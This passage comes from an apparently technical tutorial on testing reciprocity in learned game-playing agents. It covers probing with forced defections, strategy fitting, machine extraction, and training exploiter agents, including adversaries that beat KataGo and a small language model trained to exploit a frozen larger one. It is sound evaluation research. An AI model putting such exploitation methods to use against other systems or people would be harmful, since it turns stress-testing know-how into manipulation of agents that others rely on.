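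If an outcome never occurs, the tester can't estimate from the data how likely the agent is to cooperate after it. Two nice agents playing each other produce only CC, however long the game runs. The tester can create CD by having the partner defect. DC and DD require the agent to defect, and if it never does, the tester has to replace its move with D.

If an agent's only input is the previous round, the tester can work out its strategy without playing any rounds, by entering each of the four possible outcomes and reading off the response. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Algorithmic Cooperation* with Q-learning agents, which keep a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. With a one-round memory, the table has four rows, and the agent plays the action with the larger value in the row for the previous outcome. Many of the agents had learned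 win-shift lose-shift, a rule nobody had described before, in which the agent cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round.

Two agents with this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A log of their games would show that they defect after CC and cooperate after DD, but it would never contain CD or DC. Four rules fit such a log, and the only ways to tell which one the agents follow are to read the table of values or force a move.

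The intervals above also assume that only the previous round affects the agent's next move. Two-strikes grim trigger breaks this assumption. It cooperates after the first CD in a game and defects after the second, so a memory-one estimate makes it look like an agent that responds to defection by tossing a coin. To check for this, the tester can produce the same outcome after different earlier rounds and compare the agent's next moves. For agents with a longer memory, the error bars should come from resampling whole games, since rounds within a game are not independent.

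### Probing with one defection and with two

A more efficient approach is to choose the partner's moves so that likely strategies respond differently. The partner cooperates until both players are cooperating steadily, defects once, and then cooperates again. In a separate game, it defects twice in a row before cooperating again. The table gives the agent's moves in the three rounds after the partner's first defection.

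| Strategy | After one defection | After two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | C C C | C C C |
| Tit-for-tat | D C C | D D C |
| Grim trigger | D D D | D D D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D D D | D C C |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C C C | C D C |
| Two-strikes grim trigger | C C C | C D D |

A single defection by the partner distinguishes tit-for-tat from the other strategies, but grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift respond to it identically. Both keep defecting after the partner returns to cooperation. If the partner defects a second time, both players get 1 point, so win-stay lose-shift switches to cooperating and mutual cooperation resumes, while grim trigger keeps defecting.

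The double defection alone distinguishes these six strategies from each other, but adding the single defection helps distinguish them from some other rules. Three moves can form only eight patterns, so many rules give the same answer to the double defection. For example, an agent that punishes a defection for exactly two rounds, whatever its partner does in the meantime, answers the double defection with D D C, as tit-for-tat does. It also answers the single defection with D D C, while tit-for-tat answers with D C C.

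Each probe needs a new game, because a grim trigger agent defects for the rest of the game once its partner has defected. The tester should also vary the round in which the partner defects, and include a defection in the opening round. Otherwise, an agent that repeats its partner's first move for the whole game would look like one that always cooperates.

If the agent chooses at random, the tester should repeat each probe and report whole sequences of moves rather than only averages. PSO Gambler Mem1, the memory-one strategy from the 2017 tournament, responds to a single defection with C C C in 52 per cent of games and D D D in the other 48, so its average cooperation rate is 52 per cent in each of the three rounds. An agent that cooperated with 52 per cent probability in every round would have the same averages, but it would keep returning to cooperation, whereas PSO Gambler Mem1 either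 forgives at once or never does.

### Fitting a list of candidate strategies

Probes work best when the tester controls the partner. A tester who has only logs of ordinary games can instead compare the agent's moves with those that many candidate strategies would have made. The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced the usual method in 2011 to study how people play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that each player follows one strategy from a list but sometimes makes a mistake.

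For every round, a program works out what each candidate would have done given the game so far. If σ is the probability of following the strategy correctly, a candidate that matches m of the agent's moves and misses n has the likelihood

P = σ^m × (1 − σ)^n

Suppose tit-for-tat matches 19 of an agent's 20 moves, grim trigger matches 15, and σ is 0.95. The likelihood for tit-for-tat is then 19⁴, or about 130,000, times the likelihood for grim trigger. Four extra matches are enough to tell the two strategies apart clearly, provided the agent is playing one of them.

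With a group of agents, such as 1,000 separate training runs, the method estimates what share φ of them follows each strategy s. It chooses the shares and σ to maximise

log-likelihood = Σ over agents i of ln [ Σ over strategies s of φ_s × P_i(s) ]

The value of σ also shows how well the listed strategies fit the agent's play. A value near 1 means that they predict almost every move, and a value of 0.5 means that they predict no better than guessing.

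People make enough mistakes to reveal how they respond to defection, but a frozen agent that always picks its highest-valued move makes none. If an always-cooperate agent played a tit-for-tat agent, both would cooperate forever, and fitting strategies to their moves could not distinguish the two. Kasberger and colleagues therefore had each trained pair play 50 more rounds, forced one agent to deviate three times starting around round 20, and fitted strategies only to the other agent's moves.

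The researchers could also read the agents' rules directly, so they could check the method's accuracy. The next table shows the results for a game that gives a player 40 points for mutual cooperation, 25 for mutual defection, 50 for defecting on a cooperator and 12 for cooperating with a defector. Each round counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before.

| Strategy | Share read from the agents' tables | Share estimated by fitting |
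|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 23.4% | 27.0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 18.5% | 13.8% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 18.4% | 18.8% |
| Always-cooperate | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Win-shift lose-shift | 8.9% | 9.2% |
| Other | 17.5% | 13.3% |

Kasberger and colleagues consider the differences minor, and they are minor for a general picture of the population. But the fit ranks always-cooperate above tit-for-tat when the true order is the reverse, which matters more for a test of reciprocity. Part of the discrepancy may come from labeling, because the direct reading counts a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting as tit-for-tat, while the fit lists it separately.

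A bigger problem arises when the agents' real strategy is missing from the list. The method still returns shares that add up to 100 per cent, because it assigns every agent to the closest candidates. Kasberger and colleagues tested this by refitting their agents using only the strategies common among people. In the game that paid 48 points for mutual cooperation, the full list had attributed 64 per cent of the agents to win-shift lose-shift, which people never played. In the refit, σ fell from 0.99 to 0.65.

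A fall that large is a clear warning, but σ can also stay high when strategies are missing from the list. When mutual cooperation paid only 32 points and each round counted for 90 per cent as much as the one before, σ remained at 0.99 with the shorter list, even though a statistical test clearly rejected that list. Most agents in that game always defected, a strategy both lists included, so the agents that the shorter list described badly were too few to affect the overall fit much. A tester should therefore also check the fit for each agent separately.

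Which strategies belong on the list depends on how the agents trained. When Kasberger and colleagues trained them in groups of ten with changing partners, win-shift lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from strategies in the grim trigger family. Longer memories also make the list harder to draw up because, leaving aside opening moves, there are 16 deterministic rules that use one previous round, 65,536 that use two and more than 10¹⁹ that use three. For agents with a three-round memory, σ fell as low as 0.83 even with a list of 25 strategies.

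Studies of human players have found related weaknesses. According to Romero and Rosokha (2017), the method can overlook parts of a strategy that depend on more than the previous round, and those parts explained why cooperation declined in their long games. The standard version also assumes that all players make mistakes at the same rate. *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2025) drops that assumption. This would also help with trained agents, because some training runs produce nearly deterministic policies and others produce much noisier ones.

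The best safeguard is to test the fitted strategy on games that were not used to fit it. If it predicts 99 per cent of the agent's moves with familiar partners but only 70 per cent after a new kind of defection, the agent is following a different rule that produces similar moves in the original games.

### Extracting a machine from a recurrent network

Many trained agents are recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from one round to the next. These numbers can preserve information from much earlier in the game, so the agent's rule may not fit into a short table or match any strategy on a list. But the rule may still be simple, and a tester can try to rewrite it as a finite-state machine. Tit-for-tat needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and the partner's latest move determines the next state.

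To extract such a machine, the tester first runs the frozen network on many sequences of partner moves. There are only 2,046 sequences of one to ten moves, so a program can try them all. The program then groups sequences if the agent behaves the same way after them, both in the next round and after every short continuation. Each group becomes a state, and the program records which state follows each possible partner move.

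Two-strikes grim trigger shows why comparing only the next move would not be enough.

| Partner's moves so far | Agent's next move | Its move after one more defection | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| C C | C | C | No strikes |
| C D or D C | C | D | One strike |
| D D | D | D | Triggered |

The agent cooperates next in both of the first two rows, so a program that compared only the next move would merge them into one state, and the agent would seem to retaliate sometimes and not others. They are separate states because the agent responds differently to one more defection. The finished machine has three states, and once the agent reaches the third, it never cooperates again.

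Testers can instead group similar hidden states, which is faster when there are many sequences. But this can put together states that lead to different behaviour several rounds later, or separate states that always lead to the same behaviour. The groups are therefore best treated as a first guess, which testers correct by comparing the agent's responses.

If the agent chooses at random, the program should compare its probabilities of cooperating instead of single moves. The program also has to control the agent's own moves, because the same partner sequence can otherwise lead to different games. Each round then has four possible outcomes, so there are 1,024 possible five-round histories.

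The machine is only a model of the network, so the tester should check it on longer sequences and with new partners, and report how often its predictions match the network's moves. A machine built from sequences of ten moves can miss a rule triggered by an eleventh defection, and any finite set of probes has a similar limit. A small machine that predicts nearly every move is still far more informative than a score, because it shows whether the agent has a state in which it defects forever and what a partner must do to move it out of its other states.

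### Forced price cuts and the meaning of punishment

Economists have used forced deviations to study algorithms that set prices. Two competing firms face something like a prisoner's dilemma, since both earn more if both keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. High prices alone don't show that the algorithms are cooperating conditionally, because the algorithms may have failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable.

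Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning algorithms that could choose among 15 prices and remembered only each firm's last price. Once the algorithms' rules had stopped changing, the researchers forced one algorithm to make the price cut that brought the largest immediate profit, for a single period. The other algorithm responded by lowering its own price. None of the algorithms followed grim trigger, and prices were mostly back to their old level after five to seven periods. The deviating firm ended up worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases.

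The researchers also drew each pair's joint behaviour as a graph, much like a finite-state machine for two players. The graph has 225 nodes, one for each combination of prices, and an arrow from each node points to the prices the pair would charge next. In 92 per cent of sessions, every node eventually led back to the pair's usual prices, so the algorithms would recover from any deviation, including one by both firms at once.

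Critics have questioned whether the price drop is a punishment. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) argues that non-collusive strategies can produce the same pattern after a forced cut. For example, an algorithm might normally charge a fixed price but lower it by half of any amount by which its rival undercuts that price. If the rival were forced to cut its price by 10 cents, the algorithm would charge 5 cents less and prices would soon recover, although it would only be following the market.

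Calvano and colleagues partly answer this. After some small forced price cuts, both algorithms set their next-period prices even lower than the cut price. A system that only drifted back to its usual prices would not do that.

Lambin and Epivent (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward punishment schemes*, observed that price wars follow price increases as well as price cuts, which is harder to reconcile with punishment. A firm that raises its price helps its rival, so an algorithm that reacts aggressively to both may be responding to any departure from the usual prices. Replying to other critics in *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain that algorithms that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies.

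den Boer and colleagues also simplified the game to two prices, which turns it into a prisoner's dilemma with 16 possible memory-one rules. In 41 per cent of 1,000 simulations both algorithms ended up playing win-stay lose-shift, in 2.4 per cent grim trigger and in 3.6 per cent always-defect. The remaining pairs, about 53 per cent, did not settle on an equilibrium, a pair of rules from which neither player would gain by switching. The researchers conclude that most of the outcomes were not collusive.

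That conclusion goes too far for a test of reciprocity. Two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium by this definition, so any such pairs are among the 53 per cent. A tester would want to know how many of the remaining rules cooperate more after the partner cooperates, whether or not they form an equilibrium. The result for win-stay lose-shift is more useful, and *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) similarly reports that the most successful algorithms in its simplified market learned this strategy. To identify such agents, a tester needs to see what they do after both players defect.

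The dispute suggests two improvements to the probe. The first is to add a friendly deviation, such as having the partner in an iterated prisoner's dilemma cooperate once during a spell of mutual defection. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the next round, but an agent that defects after any unusual move does not. The second is to script what the partner does after deviating. In the pricing experiments, the deviating algorithm went back to its own learned rule, which often kept its price low, so it caused part of its own lost profit. If the partner returns to cooperation immediately, any further loss comes from the agent's response. A single defection then gains the partner 2 points against always-cooperate, while against tit-for-tat the partner gains 2 points and then loses 3.

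### Learners who choose their partners

An agent's strategy is easiest to identify when the agent can see very little. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) trained a population of selfish agents that chose whom to play before each round of a prisoner's dilemma. An agent could see only the most recent action of each possible partner. When playing, its network therefore had two possible inputs, cooperate or defect, and could learn only four strategies: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and reverse tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the partner's last action.

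The researchers counted the agents using each rule at different stages of training. At first nearly all of them defected. After about 2,500 episodes, they had begun to seek out cooperative partners and exploit them. Tit-for-tat then spread, which made exploitation less rewarding. After about 15,000 episodes, most agents played tit-for-tat and most encounters ended in mutual cooperation. When the researchers paired agents at random instead, the agents quickly learned to defect and never learned a cooperative strategy.

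These counts are much more informative than a cooperation rate, which would also have been high in a population of unconditional cooperators. But the agents' tit-for-tat differs from the usual kind because the last action an agent sees from its partner may have been directed at another agent. An agent that has just punished a defector therefore looks like a defector to its next partner. Anastassacos and colleagues found that punishing made agents less likely to be chosen, and that unconditional cooperators earned the most at some stages because they benefited from the punishment without punishing anyone themselves.

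A test with one fixed partner cannot distinguish two kinds of tit-for-tat: copying the partner's last action toward the agent, and copying the partner's last action toward anyone. In a two-player game, the partner's last action is always directed at the agent, so both strategies make identical moves. To separate them, the tester needs a third player. The partner, which has always cooperated with the agent, defects on the third player and then meets the agent again. An agent playing the first kind will cooperate, and one playing the second will defect.

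The agents could not see their own last move, which also ruled out strategies that depend on it, such as grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. Finding tit-for-tat in this population therefore shows that it did better than three alternatives, but is little evidence of what agents with a fuller view of the game would learn. Before interpreting any count of strategies, the tester should list the rules that the agent's inputs allow.

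### Probes in Coins and Clean Up

In games that unfold over many steps, the tester needs a deviation that clearly counts as defecting and a way to recognise the response. Coins provides both because taking the other player's coin is the obvious defection. The partner can cooperate for 200 steps, steal one coin and then cooperate again, while the tester counts how many of the partner's coins the agent takes.

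The comparison should start from identical situations. Just before the theft, the tester saves the whole simulation, including the agent's hidden state, and continues it in three copies:

- The partner steals the coin.
- The partner leaves the coin alone.
- The partner makes an odd but harmless detour.

If the agent takes more coins after the theft than in the other two copies, it is responding to the theft. If it also takes more after the detour, it is probably reacting to unfamiliar behaviour, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of grim trigger did.

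One set of copies is not enough, because the agent can retaliate only when one of the partner's coins is within reach. In the version of Coins that Eccles and colleagues used, about three of the partner's coins appear in 60 steps. A retaliating agent that gets to half of them first takes 1.5 on average, but if the timing is random, it takes none in 22 per cent of games. A cooperator that accidentally takes one coin every 500 steps takes at least one in 11 per cent of games. Over 20 games, the expected totals are 30 coins for the retaliator and 2.4 for the cooperator, so the two are easy to tell apart.

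The tester can then divide the time after the theft into periods of, say, 20 steps and treat each one as a round. An agent that takes coins in the first period and none later resembles tit-for-tat, while one that never stops resembles grim trigger. The tester should measure the agent's response as the share of reachable coins it takes, because a period in which no coin appeared would otherwise look like forgiveness.

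An agent's strategy is harder to work out in Clean Up because a partner that stops cleaning also changes the environment. An agent that cleans whenever the water is dirty would then clean more, and one that follows the apples might clean less, although neither would be responding to the partner. Eccles and colleagues describe a game in which the selfish learner periodically set out to clean and several imitators joined in. Their analysis of influence suggests that the imitators were following the learner, but they could also all have gone to the river at the same time because the water was dirty.

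To separate these explanations, the tester can have the simulator remove the waste the partner would have cleaned, so that the agent sees an idle partner but the water and apples stay as they were. In another copy, the partner keeps cleaning while the simulator adds waste. An agent that reciprocates should respond to the idle partner even when the water is clean. Players see only part of the map, so the partner has to be idle where the agent can see it. Otherwise, an agent that didn't notice will look forgiving.

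In Harvest, where a stripped patch never regrows, the tester can measure retaliation but not always forgiveness. If the partner's defection destroys the only patch within reach, the agent cannot return to cooperation. A test of forgiveness should therefore leave enough apples for both players to harvest with restraint after the defection.

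## Training a partner to exploit the agent

Almost all the partners described so far test for a weakness that somebody thought of in advance, but an agent can have others. Suppose an agent cooperates unless its partner has defected in at least five of the last ten rounds. Over 100 rounds it earns 300 points each with always-cooperate, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, and 95 with always-defect. Its average is 248.75, one point below tit-for-tat's average with the same partners. But if a partner defects in four rounds out of every ten, the agent keeps cooperating, and the partner earns 380 points to the agent's 180. Few testers would think of writing this partner, but a learning algorithm could find it by trial and error.

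### Measuring exploitability

Exploitability, as defined earlier, is the most that any partner can gain from the frozen agent. A second version measures the most that a partner can make the agent lose. For an agent X, the two are

Partner's gain = max over Z of U(Z, X) − U(C, X)

Agent's loss = V − min over Z of U(X, Z)

As before, U(Z, X) is what Z earns on average in a game against X, and C always cooperates. V is the agent's security value, which is 100 points in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Always-defect is the partner that hurts the agent in the example above most, so the agent's loss is only 5 points, but a partner can gain at least 80 points from it.

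In a zero-sum game, the tester can train a single exploiter to measure both how much a partner can gain and how much the agent can lose, because the two amounts are equal. They can differ in a social dilemma, so the tester needs to train one exploiter to raise its own return and another to lower the agent's.

A partner can gain a lot without harming the agent. For example, an agent that quickly learns the best reply to any fixed partner will exploit always-cooperate, which earns 0, and cooperate with tit-for-tat, which earns about 300. By the first formula, tit-for-tat has gained about 300 points, but the agent has also earned about 300. The tester should therefore compare both players' returns with those from mutual cooperation. The agent has been exploited if it earns well below 300 while its partner earns much more than it does.

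In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, a small language model (Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters) learned to exploit a frozen GPT-OSS-120B in a negotiation game. The small model's reward rose steadily during training while the larger model's fell, and the results against a frozen GPT-5 nano were similar. A new learner trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent found no way to exploit it. The learner cooperated instead, because cooperation was the best reply to the agent's tit-for-tat-like policy.

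Low exploitability is not evidence of reciprocity either, since an agent that always defects has a loss of zero. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), which tested agents in a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, gives the example of agents that all play moves fixed in advance and unite against anyone who deviates. These agents would be hard to exploit without being good at the game.

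### Running the search

Once the tester freezes the agent, the agent becomes part of the exploiter's environment. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that this leaves an ordinary single-agent problem, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the best response. The tester should train several exploiters with different algorithms, starting points and training lengths. A tree search, like the one that played against the Best Response Shaping agents, is also useful because it doesn't depend on a network learning the right behavior. The tester should then score the best saved version of each exploiter on new games, because the highest score among many versions is partly luck.

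It helps to try the training method first on an agent whose weakness is known. Consider a generous tit-for-tat that always cooperates after a cooperation and forgives 40 per cent of defections. Steady cooperation earns its partner 3 points a round and steady defection earns 2.6, so these two partners suggest that cooperating pays best. But alternating between defection and cooperation earns

(5 + 0.4 × 3) / 2 = 3.1

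and no partner can do better in the long run. An exploiter that settles on 3 has missed the answer. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* studies this kind of problem. For any memory-one agent, a program can find the best long-run reply by comparing 16 rules, one for each way of assigning C or D to the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

Exploiters trained by different methods can miss different weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues compared two exploiters on simple poker strategies whose true exploitability they could calculate. One combined learning with tree search, and the other was an established poker method that searches a few moves ahead and estimates the rest with a hand-written rule. The table shows how much of the true exploitability each one found.

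| Frozen player | Learned exploiter | Poker-specific search |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

The poker-specific search did well against the player that always calls because its hand-written rule happened to describe that player exactly. A tester who used only one method would have underestimated one of the three players by about a third.

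An exploiter's result is a lower bound on how much a partner can gain by exploiting the agent. If a search finds no way to exploit the agent, one may still exist. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), six agents shared a resource and could contest one another's claims. After training against a growing pool of learned exploiters, the agents held a newly trained free-rider to between 1.2 and 1.5 times a fair share, compared with 6 times for a free-rider that met no resistance. But when contested claims wasted much of the resource, a simple free-rider that always claimed took more than the trained one, which had learned to back off when others contested its claims. The trained free-rider was therefore not a best reply, since a best reply would earn at least as much as always claiming. A tester who trains exploiters should still include scripted partners such as always-defect in the comparison.

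Testing an agent against strong opponents doesn't show how badly it can lose to an opponent trained to exploit it. In Leduc poker, a small version of poker, an agent that Timbers and colleagues trained lost 0.72 points a game to a near-optimal player and about 2.2 to an exploiter trained against it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took the top-rated agent from each of several training methods for a two-player contest, froze it, and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The exploiter learned to beat every agent more than half the time.

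How much training the exploiter needs also matters. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess player who loses to one line of play and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable by the formula, although the first is far harder to beat. Testers can show the difference by reporting the exploiter's gain after different amounts of training. Agents' rankings can change as the exploiters improve. In the Diplomacy tests, some agents were less exploitable than one trained on human games when the exploiters had only a few samples of play to work from, but the best exploiters found produced no clear ranking.

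The last step is to work out how the exploiter gained. Gaining two points by defecting in the final round matters little, and an exploiter in Coins may just have taken shorter routes to its own coins. But if the exploiter gained by using a sequence of moves after which the agent cooperates unconditionally, the agent's reciprocity has a real fault. The probes and extracted machines used to identify an agent's strategy work equally well on an exploiter.

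### Extortion

Some exploiters gain by making cooperation the agent's best reply on unfair terms. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a memory-one player can force the two players' long-run average scores into a fixed relation, whatever the other player does:

extorter's score − 1 = χ × (partner's score − 1)

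The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, the extorter's surplus over mutual defection is always three times its partner's. The next table shows how to construct the strategy that enforces this ratio. The first column lists the extorter's move first.

| Previous round | Extorter's surplus | Partner's surplus | First − 3 × second | Extorter's chance of cooperating next |
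|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number in the fourth column, divided by 26, is the change from the extorter's last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, to its chance of cooperating next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The fourth column therefore also averages zero, so the extorter's average surplus is three times its partner's. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with a factor of 1 instead of 3.

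These are the long-run averages when different agents meet this extorter.

| Agent | Extorter's points per round | Agent's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always-defect | 1 | 1 |

The agent earns most by cooperating every time, although the extorter then earns almost twice as much. Press and Dyson simulated players that gradually adjusted their strategy to raise their own score against an extorter with a factor of 5. All of them ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 points to the extorter's 3.94, though Press and Dyson did not prove that this must always happen. They also proved that remembering more of the game doesn't help, since any longer-memory strategy earns the same against the extorter as some memory-one strategy.

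An agent that gives in to an extorter has no regret in the long run, because no other behaviour would have earned more from that extorter, but it is highly exploitable. Tit-for-tat gives up 0.91 points a round by refusing to give in, which brings no benefit if the extorter never changes. In an exploiter test, however, the agent is frozen and the partner learns. An exploiter that tries to extort tit-for-tat earns 1 point a round and learns that it can earn 3 by cooperating.

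To check whether a trained exploiter is an extorter, the tester can have it play several other partners and plot its surplus against theirs. An exact extorter's results lie on a straight line through the mutual-defection point. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the formal definition requires a precise algebraic relation between the probabilities of cooperating. A neural network will rarely satisfy this relation, so the tester should expect an approximate line at best.

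Biologists have questioned how far extortion can spread. Two extorters who meet earn only 1 point a round each, and *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that such strategies evolve into less coercive ones. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), related but generous strategies, which forgive defectors, did much better in evolving populations. Extorters may therefore be rare, but a tester still has reason to look for them, because anyone with access to a frozen agent could train one. People also give in to extorters. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs outperformed generous ones when the games were long and the human players knew they faced a computer. By the end, more than half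 of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

### An agent that adapts well and gets extorted

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Marissa Weis, Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues at Google trained an extorter against a learned agent. Their prisoner's dilemma lasts 100 rounds. In each round, both players score 1 point if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the cooperator scores −1. The main agents use a recurrent network that predicts how the game will continue. Before each move, an agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead, then shifts its choice towards the move that seems to score higher.

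In the first step, the researchers trained an agent only against random memory-one partners, drawing all the probabilities that define each partner uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent was not told which partner it had, so it had to work this out from the moves. When tested against particular fixed strategies, it quickly identified each one and settled on the best reply within the same game. These strategies were also memory-one, so they belonged to the same family as its training partners.

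In the second step, Weis and colleagues froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by shaping its moves so that the frozen agent, while looking for its best reply, cooperated on unfair terms. The frozen agent was exploitable because it was good at adapting. This weakness appeared only with a partner that had learned how the agent adapts. Tests with a suite of memory-one partners would have shown almost no regret, because the agent responded well to each of them.

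Weis and colleagues repeated the experiment with A2C, a standard algorithm that learns without simulating the game. The A2C exploiter earned about 1.25, compared with about 0.9 for the original exploiter. If these are points per round, the original exploiter earned less than mutual cooperation yields, so it got a larger share of a smaller total. The A2C exploiter earned more than mutual cooperation yields, and with these payoffs its victim could have averaged at most 0.5. Each exploiter faced a frozen agent trained by its own method, so either A2C finds better exploiters or its frozen agent was easier to exploit. Training both kinds of exploiter against both frozen agents would distinguish between these explanations.

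In the third step, two extorters trained against each other. During a game, each one's attempts to extort pushed the other towards cooperation. Training reinforced this change, and the pair came to cooperate. The main experiments used 10 seeds. In the A2C experiments, which used 5 seeds, the pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later collapsed into mutual defection.

This sequence is the proposed explanation for why agents learn to cooperate when they train with a mixture of learners and fixed strategies. Two observations support it. Early in mixed training, agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and then cooperated more. When the researchers told agents at the outset which partner they had, so they didn't have to infer it, the agents ended in mutual defection. The paper does not report training a new exploiter against frozen copies of the final cooperative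 agents, so whether they can be exploited is unknown.

### Hidden weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

The most thorough study of exploiter training uses the board game Go, which leaves no room for reciprocity because one player wins and the other loses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the adversary. It leads KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, a danger that KataGo does not detect. Such rings seldom arise in normal play, so KataGo's excellent results against ordinary opponents did not reveal the weakness.

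*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first added positions from the attack to KataGo's training. The defended program never lost to the original adversary, but further training raised that adversary's win rate to 92 per cent. This took 8 per cent as much computation as the defence. Another adversary learned an entirely different strategy, which leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The second defence alternated between training the adversary and training the program for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. New adversaries beat both of these defences, winning 78 per cent of games against the transformer even when it searched extensively before each move.

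The program that came out of the nine rounds also shows that one failed attempt to train an adversary can mislead a tester. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary against it, starting from an early version of the original attack. This adversary won 81 per cent of games when the program considered 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 positions, where it had stopped improving. That failure did not show that the extra search had made the program safe, because the last adversary from the nine rounds, which had a different training history, still won 42 per cent of games when the program considered 65,536 positions.

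In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, KataGo's developer suggests that an adversary tends to find one or two flaws more or less arbitrarily and then concentrate on them, since it has little reason to look for others once it is winning. A tester therefore learns more from several exploiters with different starting points than from one exploiter with a long training run. If developers retrain a reciprocating agent against the exploiters that beat it, they need newly trained exploiters to test whether the agent has learned to resist exploitation or just to recognise its old opponents.

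## Repeating the training: seeds and hyperparameters

Probes and exploiters show how one frozen agent behaves, but researchers usually want to claim that their training method produces agents that reciprocate. To support this claim, they have to repeat the training with new seeds, because runs that differ only in the seed can end in different strategies. They also have to check how much the result depends on the hyperparameters. These are settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the agent.

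### One agent observed many times

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent to a single laboratory rat and the algorithm that produced it to a subspecies. By timing one rat in a maze a thousand times, a researcher learns a lot about that rat but little about the subspecies. Similarly, a researcher who tests one trained agent in a million games learns almost nothing about what the next training run will produce. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes this mistake as having "one experimental unit, observed a million times", and recommends reducing each independent run to one number before calculating any statistics. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the same rule to language models, counting each training seed as a unit and the test prompts as repeated measurements of it.

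Suppose 60 per cent of a method's runs end in tit-for-tat and 40 per cent in always-defect. Over 100 rounds with a copy of itself, a tit-for-tat agent earns 300 points and an always-defect agent earns 100. An average over five runs then has a standard error of about 44 points. Playing more games can't reduce this error, because each agent's score is already exact.

Cross-play between runs can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Ten runs form 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so one agent that always defects can spoil nine pairs. Error bars should therefore come from resampling the runs rather than the pairs.

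### When the mean describes no agent

The method in the example averages 220 points, but none of its agents scores 220. Its average behaviour is just as misleading. Some agents reciprocate fully and the others not at all, but the average chance of cooperating across runs is 0.6 after the partner cooperates and 0 after the partner defects, which suggests that each agent reciprocates only some of the time.

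Patterson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a standard algorithm, on a simple driving task. The average return was about −425, but most agents got about −450 and a smaller group about −250. On another task, about 5 per cent of runs failed badly. A set of ten runs has a 60 per cent chance of including none of these failures, which makes the method look better and more consistent than it is. Estimating the average accurately took about 30 runs.

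Some researchers drop the best and worst quarters of their results before averaging, to limit the effect of outliers. Patterson and colleagues warn that this can hide real failures. If 4 of 20 runs produce agents that always defect and the other 16 cooperate fully, the trimmed average shows full cooperation.

A tester should report how many runs ended in each strategy. For a continuous measure such as recovery time, a tolerance interval gives the range expected to contain the results of, say, 90 per cent of the agents a method produces. Unlike an error bar around the mean, it doesn't shrink towards zero as more runs are added. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) uses Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether results have more than one peak, before accepting a claim about a mechanism. With only five runs, the test can easily miss a second peak, so plotting all five is safer.

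### Cooperation that depended on the seed

An appendix to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) shows how much the seed can matter for LOLA, the early opponent-shaping method. The agents play a prisoner's dilemma only once, so they have no past behaviour to reciprocate. Each agent sees a number measuring how much their policies differ, and can learn a policy of cooperating only with similar partners. The results are therefore evidence about LOLA's reliability, and only indirectly about reciprocity.

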